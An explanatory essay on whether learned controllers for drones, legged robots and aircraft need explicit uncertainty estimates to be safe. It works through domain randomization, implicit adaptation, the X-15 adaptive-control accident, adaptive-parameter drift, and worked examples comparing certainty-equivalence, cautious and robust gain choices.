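# Whether learned controllers need explicit uncertainty estimates to be safe

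## What learned control is and what explicit uncertainty means

Learned control is the control of a physical system, such as an aircraft, a car, a robot or a drug pump, by a rule learned through training rather than written by hand. The training may use recorded data, a simulator or the machine itself. Learned controllers already fly drones and steer walking robots, but they sometimes fail in conditions their makers did not foresee. Where a single failure can do serious harm, good average behaviour is not enough, and many engineers want a statement of how far the controller, or the model behind it, may be wrong. Explicit uncertainty quantification means giving such a statement, as a number, a range, a set or a distribution. People disagree about whether a learned controller can be safe without it, and part of the disagreement is over what the terms mean.

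### A drone that holds its height

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) flew a small drone in a laboratory while it was still learning its only task, which was to stay at a set height. This section takes most of its vocabulary from their set-up.

The *state* of a system is the set of variables that describe it at one moment. For the drone, these are the altitude x₁ and the vertical speed x₂. The *action* is the motor thrust u, on a scale from 0 (off) to 1 (full). The *policy* is the rule that maps past observations to the next action. Control engineers usually call it the controller, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) uses the two words interchangeably. A crude policy would increase the thrust when the drone is too low and reduce it when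 the drone is too high, using new measurements many times a second.

A *model* predicts how the state changes. For the drone it has two lines:

- rate of change of x₁ = x₂
- rate of change of x₂ = k·u + g + k₀ + d(x)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, −9.8 m/s², and k and k₀ are constants that the team found by putting the drone on a scale and measuring how much the reading fell as thrust increased. The last term, d(x), is the *disturbance*, which is any acceleration the rest of the formula leaves out, such as that caused by the cushion of air between the rotors and the floor. The *safety constraint* is that x₁ stays between 0 metres (the floor) and 2.8 metres (the ceiling).

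*Safe Learning in Robotics*, a standard survey by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), distinguishes three kinds of constraint by how strict they are. The system always satisfies a hard constraint, and it satisfies a probabilistic constraint with at least a stated probability. The design only encourages the system to satisfy a soft constraint. For the drone, a hard constraint would mean never touching the floor, a probabilistic one would mean staying off it with a probability of at least 99.9%, and a soft one would mean losing points in training for touching it.

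### Two routes to a learned controller

One way to build a learned controller is to fit a model to data and compute a policy from it. On the drone, this means recording thrust and motion, estimating d(x) from the difference between prediction and measurement, and computing a good thrust for each state. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) did this on a larger scale with the four-legged robot ANYmal D. They recorded about an hour of walking, fitted a neural network that predicts the robot's next observations, and trained a walking policy entirely on that network's predictions. *SkyJEPA* (2026) also uses a learned predictive model, for a 1.3 kg quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), but fits it to simulated flights.

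The other way is to skip the fitted model and train the policy directly in a simulator by reinforcement learning. An algorithm tries actions, receives a score, and shifts the policy toward actions that scored well. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) uses a score that falls with distance from the target and drops by 100 points when the simulated quadrotor leaves its permitted region, which in practice makes the region's boundary a soft constraint. The simulator is also a model, written by engineers instead of fitted, and it too is wrong in places.

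The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, which means training one policy on many simulated versions of the system with randomly drawn parameters. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a simulator, recommends multiplying a small drone's mass by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and its thrust coefficient by one between 0.85 and 1.15, both redrawn for every practice flight. *RoVerFly* (2025) adds something close to the height-holding problem, a random push that acts below a height of half a metre and grows as the drone descends.

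In a test in *GzDRL* (2026), a training toolkit, a quadrotor balanced a pendulum. The policy trained with mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10% scored lower in training than one trained on a single fixed vehicle (398 against 428), but higher on 1,000 flights with varied parameters (643 against 440). The spreads were wide, and only the first policy had trained on the kind of variation used in the test, so the result is little evidence of how either would handle a vehicle outside that range. Designers also have to choose the range. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the mass of its racing drones by 5%, while *SkyJEPA* varies it by 50%.

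A policy may also have a memory, which makes *implicit adaptation* possible. This means the policy adjusts to the system it is controlling without reporting an estimate of that system's properties or the uncertainty in that estimate. For example, if a water bottle is hung under a drone, the policy commands its usual thrust and the drone climbs more slowly than before. That history changes the contents of the memory, and the next command is larger. The program never outputs a mass. Eschmann and colleagues built a policy of this kind with only 2,084 parameters by having it imitate 1,000 separate policies, each trained on a different simulated quadrotor.

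### What there is to be uncertain about

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the weight of the bottle, and more data could reduce it. More data would not remove *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system itself, such as the exact timing of the next gust.

Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which seems random until somebody knows the coin's full physical state. In drone research, Fisac and colleagues treat the disturbance d(x) as a fixed but unknown function of the state, so the push from a fan on the floor is something to be learned. A follow-up simulation in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*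 (2021) instead draws the fan's push at random from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on altitude, which makes part of the fan's effect aleatoric.

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is collected where it can resolve what is unknown. Suppose every recorded flight stayed above one metre, and the air cushion near the floor has one of two strengths that make no difference higher up. A thousand more flights above one metre would not help the engineers determine which strength is correct, but one pass at twenty centimetres would. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for a minimal case in which a hidden fair coin determines the outcome at one location while all the data come from another. The uncertainty stays at one bit however large the dataset grows, but a single observation at the right location removes it. This is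 a problem for safety because the most informative places to fly are often those that people avoid because of the risk.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and sent to Boston in winter. Fisac and colleagues deliberately produced a shift for the drone. They assumed a disturbance of at most 2 m/s² in either direction, which was ample in still air, then switched on a fan near the floor about 45 seconds into the flight. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without a check on whether the assumption still held, but stayed out of the disturbed air when the check was used. The demonstration covers only one vehicle and gives no failure rate, but it shows how a sound calculation can rest on an assumption that is no longer true.

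*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A method that gives 95% intervals for d(x) is calibrated if the true disturbance falls inside them about 95 times in 100. In another of the team's flights, the program computed such intervals from the first ten seconds of data. The measured disturbance then kept drifting toward the edge of the interval, and the region the program had marked as safe turned out to be too large. Twenty seconds of data gave a more conservative region. Rudner and Toner add that a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on data that differ from its training data, a problem for any method of estimating uncertainty.

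### Three places for an explicit statement

An uncertainty estimate can inform the controller's designer, the controller itself, or the person who decides whether to deploy it.

Engineers account for *design-time uncertainty* when they train or compute the controller, not while it runs. Suppose, for illustration, that with a perfect model, full thrust slows a falling drone at 5 m/s². A drone falling at 2 m/s then needs 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.40 metres to stop. If a disturbance could pull it down by a further 1.5 m/s², that leaves only 3.5 m/s² of braking, and the stopping distance grows to 0.57 metres. A safety controller designed for the longer distance has to step in earlier. Fisac and colleagues used this ±1.5 m/s² bound in their first experiment. The learning policy began with every weight at zero, so the drone dropped. At the edge of the computed safe region, the safety controller commanded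 full thrust, and within about a minute the learned policy was roughly following its target. Throughout the flight, the safety controller used a stored table computed with that bound, and the bound was not re-estimated.

*Run-time uncertainty* is an estimate that the program computes during operation and can use to change the action or trigger a fallback. For example, the check in the fan experiment compares incoming measurements with the assumed disturbance and switches to the safety controller when confidence in the assumption falls too low.

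*Assurance uncertainty* is an outside statement of how often the finished controller may fail. If the drone completes 1,000 independent test flights without a crash, standard statistics put its crash rate below about 0.3% per flight with 95% confidence, provided that later flights resemble the tests. The controller itself need not contain an uncertainty estimate. Because a single rate can hide differences between situations, *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate tally for each one. The remaining uncertainty after n observations is W/(n + W), where W is typically 2 for a safe-or-unsafe outcome. If 990 of the drone's flights took place in still air and 10 near a fan, the uncertainty is 0.002 for still air and 0.17 for the fan.

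A run-time uncertainty estimate can allow a higher miss rate in testing, but only after somebody has measured how well the estimate works. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, consider a stop-sign detector that may cause an unflagged dangerous miss in at most 0.2% of cases. Once they allow for occasional use outside the intended conditions, tests have to show a miss rate of 0.15% or less. If a run-time monitor demonstrably catches 30% of the dangerous misses, the tests need only show a rate of about 0.21% or less.

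### Borderline cases

Whether a fixed safety margin counts as explicit uncertainty depends on how it was derived. Suppose the drone may never descend below 17 centimetres. If an engineer got that figure from the stopping distances above (0.57 minus 0.40), it follows from a stated bound on the model's error, and the uncertainty is explicit at design time. Brunke and colleagues describe a general version of this method, in which the designer computes how far the real system can stray from its predicted path and shrinks the permitted region by that much. If the engineer chose 17 centimetres because it felt comfortable, the drone would fly identically, but the uncertainty would not be explicit because nobody has said how wrong the model may be.

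A worst-case set, such as "the disturbance is between −1.5 and +1.5 m/s²", counts as an uncertainty estimate even though it contains no probabilities, because it bounds how far the model may be wrong. It is a design-time estimate if it stays fixed and a run-time estimate if the program revises it in flight and acts on the revision.

The hidden state of a recurrent network (the memory in a policy like RAPTOR's) is harder to classify. Eschmann and colleagues never trained their policy to report anything about the vehicle. Afterwards they fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that converts the hidden state into a number, and recovered the ratio of thrust to weight with an R² of 0.949, where 1 is perfect. The hidden state therefore contains this information, but the probe gives a best guess with no error bar, and the policy flies without the probe, so this is implicit adaptation. It would become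 run-time uncertainty if somebody added an estimate of how reliable the guess is and used that estimate to trigger a fallback. The same policy does have explicit uncertainty at design time, because the team had to specify the ranges from which it drew the 1,000 training vehicles.

An ensemble's uncertainty estimate is easiest to overlook when it is used only in training. Li and colleagues' model makes five predictions of what the robot will observe next, and their variance, u, estimates epistemic uncertainty. During training, the policy receives its ordinary score minus λ·u, where λ is the penalty's weight. The robot walked with λ at 1.0. At 0.5 or below, the policy exploited errors in the model and failed badly outside it, and at 2 or above the robot mostly stood still. The finished policy is a plain network that takes inputs such as speeds and joint positions, but no uncertainty estimate.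 Someone who inspected only the deployed robot could conclude that its controller had succeeded without uncertainty estimates, although one was used throughout its training.

### Three senses of "necessary"

Whether a drone hits the floor depends on its thrust commands and the physics. If a policy happens to give an adequate command in every situation it meets, the drone is safe even without an explicit uncertainty estimate. To show that such estimates are necessary for safe behavior, one would have to defend the very strong claim that no policy without them could choose the right actions.

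A weaker claim is that explicit uncertainty estimates are necessary for reaching safe behaviour in practice. Even if a good policy exists, engineers with limited data and time may fail to find it unless they account for what they do not know. Li and colleagues' penalty is evidence for this claim in one method that learns from recorded data. It supports using uncertainty estimates at design time, but does not show whether the robot needs one while it walks.

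In another sense, an explicit uncertainty estimate is necessary if no one can be *justified in believing that the behaviour is safe* without it. Two identical drones with identical policies are equally safe, but if only one owner has records of a thousand test flights, only that owner has what Kläs and colleagues, quoting a standard definition of assurance, call "grounds for justified confidence". An explicit statement of uncertainty seems hardest to avoid here, because "failures are rare" is a claim about a rate that people know only from finite evidence. Even so, *Safe AI* (2022) describes qualitative approaches that build confidence by removing sources of doubt one at a time, so the need for justification does not by itself imply a need for numbers.

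Whether explicit uncertainty estimates are needed may depend on whether the goal is to operate safely, to design a safe controller, or to justify trusting one. A controller could be safe without any estimate, but very hard to find at design time without one, and nobody might have good reason to trust it until someone has bounded its failure rate from outside. Anyone who claims that adaptation alone is not enough therefore needs to specify which of these goals they mean.

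## The argument that adaptation alone is not enough

In technical papers, the claim that a learned controller needs more than adaptation often takes up one sentence of the introduction. Written out, it takes five premises to get from the danger of failure to the need for an uncertainty estimate:

1. Where one failure is very costly, good average performance is not enough.
2. Implicit adaptation is unreliable outside the conditions of training and gives no sign of having left them.
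3. An explicit uncertainty estimate can give that sign accurately enough to act on.
4. The controller, or something attached to it, can turn the sign into a safe action in time.
5. Nothing else gives the same protection.

This version of the argument concerns run-time uncertainty, because the sign has to arrive while the machine is operating. The first four premises describe a problem and one remedy for it. Someone could accept all four and still regard uncertainty estimates as optional, because the problem may have other remedies. The claim that controllers need these estimates therefore depends entirely on premise 5.

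### Two controllers and a short test

Suppose that two controllers can fly the same delivery mission. Controller A costs 1 unit per mission and fails once in 1,000 missions, and each failure costs 10,000. Controller B flies more slowly and costs 5 units per mission, but it fails only once in 100,000. Their expected costs per mission are:

- A: 1 + 10,000/1,000 = 11
- B: 5 + 10,000/100,000 = 5.1

B's expected cost is less than half of A's, but A would probably look better in a test programme. The probability that A completes 500 test missions without a failure is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 0.61, and the engineers would then see an average cost of 1 for A and 5 for B. B would complete the same number without a failure with probability 0.995, so a clean record raises the odds that a controller is like B rather than A by a factor of only 1.6. The engineers would have to fly about 3,000 missions to have a 95%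 chance of seeing A fail at least once.

The true average, with failures included, ranks the two controllers correctly. A short test will probably miss the largest term in that average and so rank them wrongly. If the penalty for a failure were less than about 4,000, A would be the better choice. The first premise therefore holds only where the penalty is high enough, but there it is hard to dispute. It doesn't yet show that a controller needs uncertainty estimates, because B has none and just flies more slowly.

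### The loss of the X-15

Worries about adaptation are much older than today's neural networks. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is so thin that control surfaces have almost no effect. One of the three X-15s had a self-adjusting flight controller, the Honeywell MH-96.

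NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the aircraft's adaptive controller, the MH-96, worked. The controller compared the rotation rate the pilot asked for with the actual rate and multiplied the difference by a *gain*, which set how strongly the control surfaces responded. The aircraft needed a high gain in thin air, but the same gain in dense air would have made it oscillate. The MH-96 raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability, then used the size of the resulting small oscillation to hold the gain there, without measuring the air. Engineers wrote this rule by hand, so it was not learned control, but it was an almost pure case of implicit adaptation. The gain carried information about the air, but the system output neither an estimate of the air's effect nor any confidence in one.

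This worked well on most flights. NASA considered it a strength that designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. Pilots generally did not notice when an electronic component failed, partly because the adaptive gain compensated for the fault. This was convenient for the pilots, but it also hid evidence of the fault.

Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe two ways the controller could set the wrong gain. It detected its own oscillation through a filter that passed a narrow band of frequencies. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements also contain those frequencies, so they could lower the gain when it had been correct. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation. The gain then rose past the point of instability, until the control surfaces were swinging back and forth as fast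 as their actuators could move them.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft up for its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events. One minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc, disturbing the electrical system for almost three minutes. During that time, according to Thompson and Welsh, the disturbance frequently drove the gains too low and slowed their recovery. Adams reported computer and instrument malfunction lights, and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. The flight controller on the ground kept telling him that he looked good. The nose drifted to the right, and just under four minutes after launch Adams reported a spin. The X-15 came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to their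 limits at 26 degrees per second, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up. Adams died in what *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, by Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), calls the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from those oscillations, but they find causes well beyond the controller:

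- Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment before its installation.
- Ground staff had corrupted data and reports of malfunctions in front of them and did not abort the mission, which would very likely have made the flight recoverable.
- The main attitude instrument had two display modes, and Adams seems to have read one as if it were the other.
- He had no backup source of reliable information at high altitude.
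- He did not disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, a step that would probably have prevented the oscillations.

*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) similarly emphasizes electrical power and instrument failures and oversights in interface design. NASA did not abandon adaptive control either. Its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15.

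The accident supports only part of premise 2. The adaptation went wrong under conditions that its designers had not planned for. But there were many signs of trouble, starting a minute after launch, and none led to a safe action, so the accident is at least as much a lesson about premise 4. A confidence estimate for the gain might have helped, or it might only have added a third warning light to the two already showing on the panel.

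In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have coped with the electrical fault. They simulated the aircraft with its MH-96 controller and modelled the fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated X-15 drifted about 15 degrees off its heading and then dived into a spin, and its adaptive gain oscillated. With a redesigned controller and the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre.

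The redesigned controller also adapts, and it computes no confidence in flight. It differs in that its designers modeled an unknown loss of control effectiveness, accounted for how far the surfaces can move, and limited the adaptive parameters. These choices specify at design time how the model may be wrong, so the result is some evidence against the idea that only a run-time estimate can protect an adaptive controller.

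This simulation isn't strong evidence, though. The simulated fault was exactly the kind the new controller's design allowed for. Dydek and colleagues reconstructed events from the radio transcript because they believed no flight recording was available, although Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight. Their simulation also failed to reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. They write that with today's controllers all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely, but simulating one fault is far from enough to establish that.

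### Instability that the output hides

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved stability for a family of adaptive controllers, assuming that the designer knew certain facts about the system's structure. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) examines what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong.

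In their main example, the controller was designed for a machine whose output follows its input with a simple lag. As it ran, the controller adjusted two numbers, one that multiplied the command and one that multiplied the measured output. The simulated machine had the expected lag, plus a fast, heavily damped response that the model left out. Real machines always have some fast behaviour like this. The team commanded a constant output of 2.0 and added a ripple, 0.5·sin(8t), to the output. The output appeared to settle, apart from a regular ripple, but the number that multiplied the measured output kept drifting until the system went unstable.

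The drift follows from the adjustment rule, which changes each number at a rate proportional to the product of the tracking error e and a measured signal w. If the ripple appears in both, they have the form:

- e = a·sin(ωt + φ)
- w = b + c·sin(ωt)

The ripple averages to zero in each signal, but the product of two sine waves of the same frequency generally does not. Here the average of e·w is ½·a·c·cos φ. The rule adds this up over time, so the number changes by

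½·a·c·cos φ·t + terms that stay bounded

and the drift goes on for as long as the ripple does. A smaller ripple only delays the failure. Since a and c both shrink with the disturbance, halving it makes the drift four times slower. The team found the same drift at every disturbance frequency they tried, and even with a constant disturbance.

This illustrates the second half of premise 2 better than the X-15 does. An engineer who judged the controller by its output would have seen nothing alarming for most of the run.

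In a commentary printed with the article, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström blamed the data. A constant command contains only enough information to determine one number, but the algorithm was adjusting two. Many pairs of values therefore fitted the data about equally well, and the disturbance could push the controller along the line of such pairs. For the same reason, more flights above one metre would not settle the question in the earlier drone example. Åström suggested monitoring whether the command varies enough to be informative. If it does not, the system can add small test signals or stop adapting, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". This check is close to a run-time uncertainty estimate because it tests whether the data can support the controller's adjustments, though it need not estimate how wrong they are.

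Rohrs and colleagues ultimately accepted adaptive control only where a stable backup controller or some other "safety net" could guarantee stability. They had been harsher in a 1983 report, an earlier version of the paper, where they denied that the existing algorithms were serious practical alternatives to other methods. The later recommendation requires a way to act safely, but not an uncertainty estimate to trigger it. A backup could instead take over when the tracking error became too large, though in the example above that might be rather late.

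Theorists have since solved much of the problem. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues derive robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems whose full state can be measured, using an algorithm that keeps the adaptive parameter inside a fixed boundary. Vernade and colleagues recount that adaptive-control researchers have spent much of the past three decades constructing *Lyapunov functions*, energy-like quantities that prove a system is stable because they never increase while the controller runs. The 1985 result is therefore evidence against one family of algorithms, and adaptation with better safeguards could still work. The result also does not automatically apply to the memory of a trained neural network, which changes by a different rule.

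### From useful to necessary

Premises 3 and 4 can be true without making uncertainty estimates necessary, as a small change to Controller A shows. Suppose A gets a monitor that raises an alarm before 95% of its failures, and a fallback controller that saves 90% of those missions. Together they prevent 85.5% of failures, and the failure rate drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,900. Suppose also that 2% of missions end early because of false alarms, at a cost of 20 each. The expected cost per mission is then about

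1 + 1.45 + 0.40 = 2.85

which is better than 11 for the original A and 5.1 for B. Anyone who could buy such a monitor should do so. But if a regulator allowed at most one failure in 50,000 missions, the monitored controller would miss the requirement, and B would meet it with no monitor at all.

The benefit also depends heavily on how good the monitor is. If it raised an alarm before only 30% of failures, with everything else unchanged, the expected cost would be 8.7, and B's would again be lower.

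A safety rule used by Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, shows what happens when the estimate itself is wrong. A simulated robot learns how it responds to commands while it steers around obstacles. For each action it predicts a safety score, m, which is negative if the robot would be approaching an obstacle too fast. The rule permits the action only if

m − ζ − c·σ ≥ 0

where ζ is a small fixed margin, σ is the estimated standard deviation of the score, and c depends on the required probability. For 99%, c is about 2.33. Now suppose that σ is half of what it should be. An action that just satisfies the rule then keeps the margin with a probability of about 88%, while the program still works with the figure of 99%. An uncertainty estimate can therefore fail as quietly as the drifting parameter did.

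Ataei and Dhiman note that overestimating uncertainty is also a problem, because it makes the robot too cautious to enter places with several obstacles close together. The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the method. In a simple one-dimensional test, the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.07 for their method and 0.52 for a standard ensemble of neural networks.

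Premise 5 has to rule out every other form of protection, and there are several candidates. An operator can restrict a drone to low speeds or keep it away from people. A backup controller can take over whenever measured height falls below a threshold, which requires no estimate of what the main controller has failed to learn. Designers can bound the adaptive parameters or build in a fixed margin for the worst disturbance they consider possible.

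Some of these alternatives also rely on explicit uncertainty, but it is stated at design time. A speed limit is an example, like the drone's height margin, if somebody derived it from a bound on the model's error. Premise 5 is therefore fairly plausible if "explicit uncertainty" covers every stated bound, because few alternatives remain. It is a much stronger claim if the term covers only estimates computed during operation, and a slow, well-understood controller like B is then enough to cast doubt on it.

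### Who defends the strong view

Ataei and Dhiman begin by stating that uncertainty-aware controllers which guarantee safety "are critical for safety critical applications". Other papers on control with learned models open similarly. The *DADEE* experiments compare one method of estimating uncertainty with another. Such a comparison can show that better estimates lead to fewer simulated crashes, which supports premise 3, but not that a robot with some other kind of protection would have crashed.

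In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) do argue for necessity, and for AI systems in general. Their approach combines a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, with a *safety specification*, which states what effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the drone that holds its height, the world model could be the two equations of motion with a stated range for the disturbance. The specification would be a height between 0 and 2.8 metres, and the verifier would have to prove that no disturbance in the range could push the drone outside those limits.

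They argue that AI safety needs quantitative guarantees of this kind and that the main alternatives are inadequate. But such a scheme can handle uncertainty entirely in the world model and the proof, so a controller could satisfy it without estimating anything in flight. The guarantee is also only as good as the model. A proof that assumed a disturbance of at most 2 m/s² would have stopped applying to the drone when the fan was turned on.

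A related proposal does use the estimate at run time. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a guardrail that bounds the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. This probability depends on which hypothesis about the world is true, but the true hypothesis is unknown. To compute the simplest bound, the guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's probability given the data by the probability of harm if that hypothesis is true. It then selects the hypothesis with the largest product and uses the probability of harm under that hypothesis as the bound.

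By construction, the product of probability and predicted harm is at least as large for the selected hypothesis as for the true one. With enough independent data, the true hypothesis becomes the most probable, so the selected hypothesis must predict at least as much harm for its product to be as large. The bound is therefore no lower than the true risk.

The method can be too cautious. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and put the chance of harm at 0.001, 0.02 and 0.9. The products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.009. The method selects the hypothesis with the largest product, which here is the least likely one, and reports a bound of 0.9. If the most likely hypothesis is correct, the guardrail has blocked an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. The result also requires the true hypothesis to be on the list from the start, and it is not obvious in practice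 how much data is enough. Bengio and colleagues themselves leave the step from theory to a working guardrail as an open problem.

In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, a paper for the 2020 DATE conference on electronic system design, car industry engineers Aravantinos and Schlicht examined claims about object detection in self-driving cars. One paper they quote calls uncertainty quantification "a prerequisite" for using neural networks in safety-critical applications. They found a strong "gut feeling" behind such statements, but little explanation of how an uncertainty estimate fits into a safety engineer's work.

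Aravantinos and Schlicht themselves treat an uncertainty estimate as a fault detector. Safety engineers first try to reduce failures before deployment, for example through redundancy. If they can't show that this is enough, they add mechanisms that detect faults during operation and respond to them. An uncertainty estimate can detect faults, but somebody still has to list the relevant ones, such as "car mistaken for a pedestrian", and design the response. On this account, premises 3 and 4 describe one established kind of safety mechanism among several, and whether a system needs it depends on what the other measures have achieved. Aravantinos and Schlicht also insist that safety is a property of the whole vehicle, never of a neural network alone, so the brakes, the other sensors and the speed limit all matter.

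They also doubt that engineers need to settle what an uncertainty value of 0.3 means. A fault is either present or absent, so the number matters only if it crosses a threshold. They think the most promising approach is to set that threshold, run the system on test data and count how many faults the alarm catches, which safety engineers call *diagnostic coverage*. Their subject is perception, but engineers could do the same count for a controller, and also for a plain height sensor or a limit on tracking error. If one of those simpler alarms caught the same failures as early as the uncertainty alarm, with no more false alarms, premise 5 would be false for that machine.

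## Three ways to control a machine whose response is uncertain

It is easier to see what an uncertainty estimate adds on a machine simple enough to work out by hand. Take a balancing robot, and let x be its tilt away from upright. One moment later its tilt is

x' = 1.5x + bu

where u is the motor command. With the motor off, the tilt grows by half at every step. The number b is the robot's response, meaning how far one unit of command moves it. Engineers who have tested similar motors believe that b lies between 0.4 and 1.8, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. They don't know where in that range a new robot falls.

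The policy is u = −kx, which pushes against the tilt in proportion to its size. The designer has to choose only the gain, k. Putting the policy into the model gives

x' = (1.5 − bk)x

The tilt shrinks toward zero if the multiplier in brackets is between −1 and 1, so bk has to be between 0.5 and 2.5. If the multiplier is negative, the robot swings past upright, and if it is below −1, each swing is wider than the last.

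### Three designs and their gains

*Certainty equivalence* means designing a controller as if the estimated model were exactly true. The best estimate of b is 1, which makes the multiplier 1.5 − k, so a gain of 1.5 should bring the robot upright in one step. But if b is really 1.8, the multiplier is 1.5 − 1.8 × 1.5 = −1.2, and the robot swings wider with each step until it falls.

A second designer minimises the average squared tilt at the next step, taken over all the robots that might turn up. Since bk has mean k and variance 0.25k², the average of (1.5 − bk)² is

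(1.5 − k)² + 0.25k²

The first term is the error on a typical robot, and the second is the extra error expected because the motor's strength is uncertain. The derivative, −2(1.5 − k) + 0.5k, is zero at k = 1.5/(1 + 0.25) = 1.2. Control theorists call this *cautious control*. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) derives the general rule for a system x' = ax + bu. If b has mean μ and variance σ², and there is no penalty on commands, the gain is aμ/(μ² + σ²). More uncertainty therefore means a weaker push, and certainty equivalence is the same rule with σ² set to zero.

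*Robust control* means designing for the worst system in a stated set. Here the worst robot is always at one end of the range. The multiplier's size is 1.5 − 0.4k for the weakest motor and 1.8k − 1.5 for the strongest. Raising k shrinks the first and enlarges the second, so the worst case is smallest when they are equal, at k = 3/2.2 = 1.36. The multiplier's size is then at most 0.955 for every robot in the range.

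The table gives the multiplier under each design, with unstable values in italics. The last column is for a motor weaker than anyone expected.

| Design | Gain k | b = 0.4 | b = 1 | b = 1.8 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 | *−1.20* | *1.20* |
| Lowest average | 1.20 | *1.02* | 0.30 | −0.66 | *1.26* |
| Worst case | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.95 | *1.23* |

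Only gains between 1.25 and 1.39 stabilise every robot in the stated range. Certainty equivalence gives a gain above 1.39, and the average design gives one below 1.25.

Some kinds of uncertainty don't change the best gain. Suppose that b is known to be 1, but gusts of wind add a random push with mean zero. The average squared tilt is (1.5 − k)²x² plus the variance of the gusts. The second term doesn't contain k, so the best gain is 1.5 however strong the wind. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli, 2014) explains why this holds for all linear systems with quadratic costs, as long as nothing limits the state or the command. A designer in that situation doesn't need an estimate of the wind to choose the command, but does need one to predict how often the robot will lean past 20 degrees. Uncertainty about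 the response does affect the best gain, because the command multiplies the response, so pushing harder makes the outcome less certain.

### Reaching the cautious gain without a variance

Domain randomization can find the gain of 1.2 without anyone computing a variance. Suppose an engineer trains the policy on two simulated robots, with responses of 0.5 and 1.5, starting from k = 1.5. The weak robot's multiplier is 0.75, so a larger gain would help it, while the strong robot's is −0.75, so a smaller gain would help it. Because the strong robot's tilt is three times as sensitive to the gain, training lowers k until the two robots' effects on it cancel at 1.2.

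The finished policy is a single number, with no variance estimate. As with RAPTOR, uncertainty entered the design through the choice of training robots, whose responses happen to have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

Real training uses many more simulated systems, and how the engineer draws them affects the resulting controller. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proves that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, training reaches the controller with the best average performance if it draws new systems at every update and the engineer chooses the step sizes and similar settings well. Drawing new systems at every update gave better controllers than training on one fixed set, and the controllers varied less from run to run.

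### Caution on average and safety in the worst case

The gain of 1.2 is stable on both training robots, so the training run would show no instability. On a robot with b = 0.4, the tilt grows by 2% per step and doubles every 35 steps, which is slow enough that it could go unnoticed in a short practice run.

The averages do not show this. With each step, the average squared tilt shrinks to 0.45 of its previous value under the cautious gain, 0.48 under the worst-case gain and 0.56 under certainty equivalence. The worst-case gain leaves about 7% more average squared tilt per step than the cautious gain, but it is the only one of the three that never fails in the stated range. That increase is worth accepting where a single failure would be very harmful.

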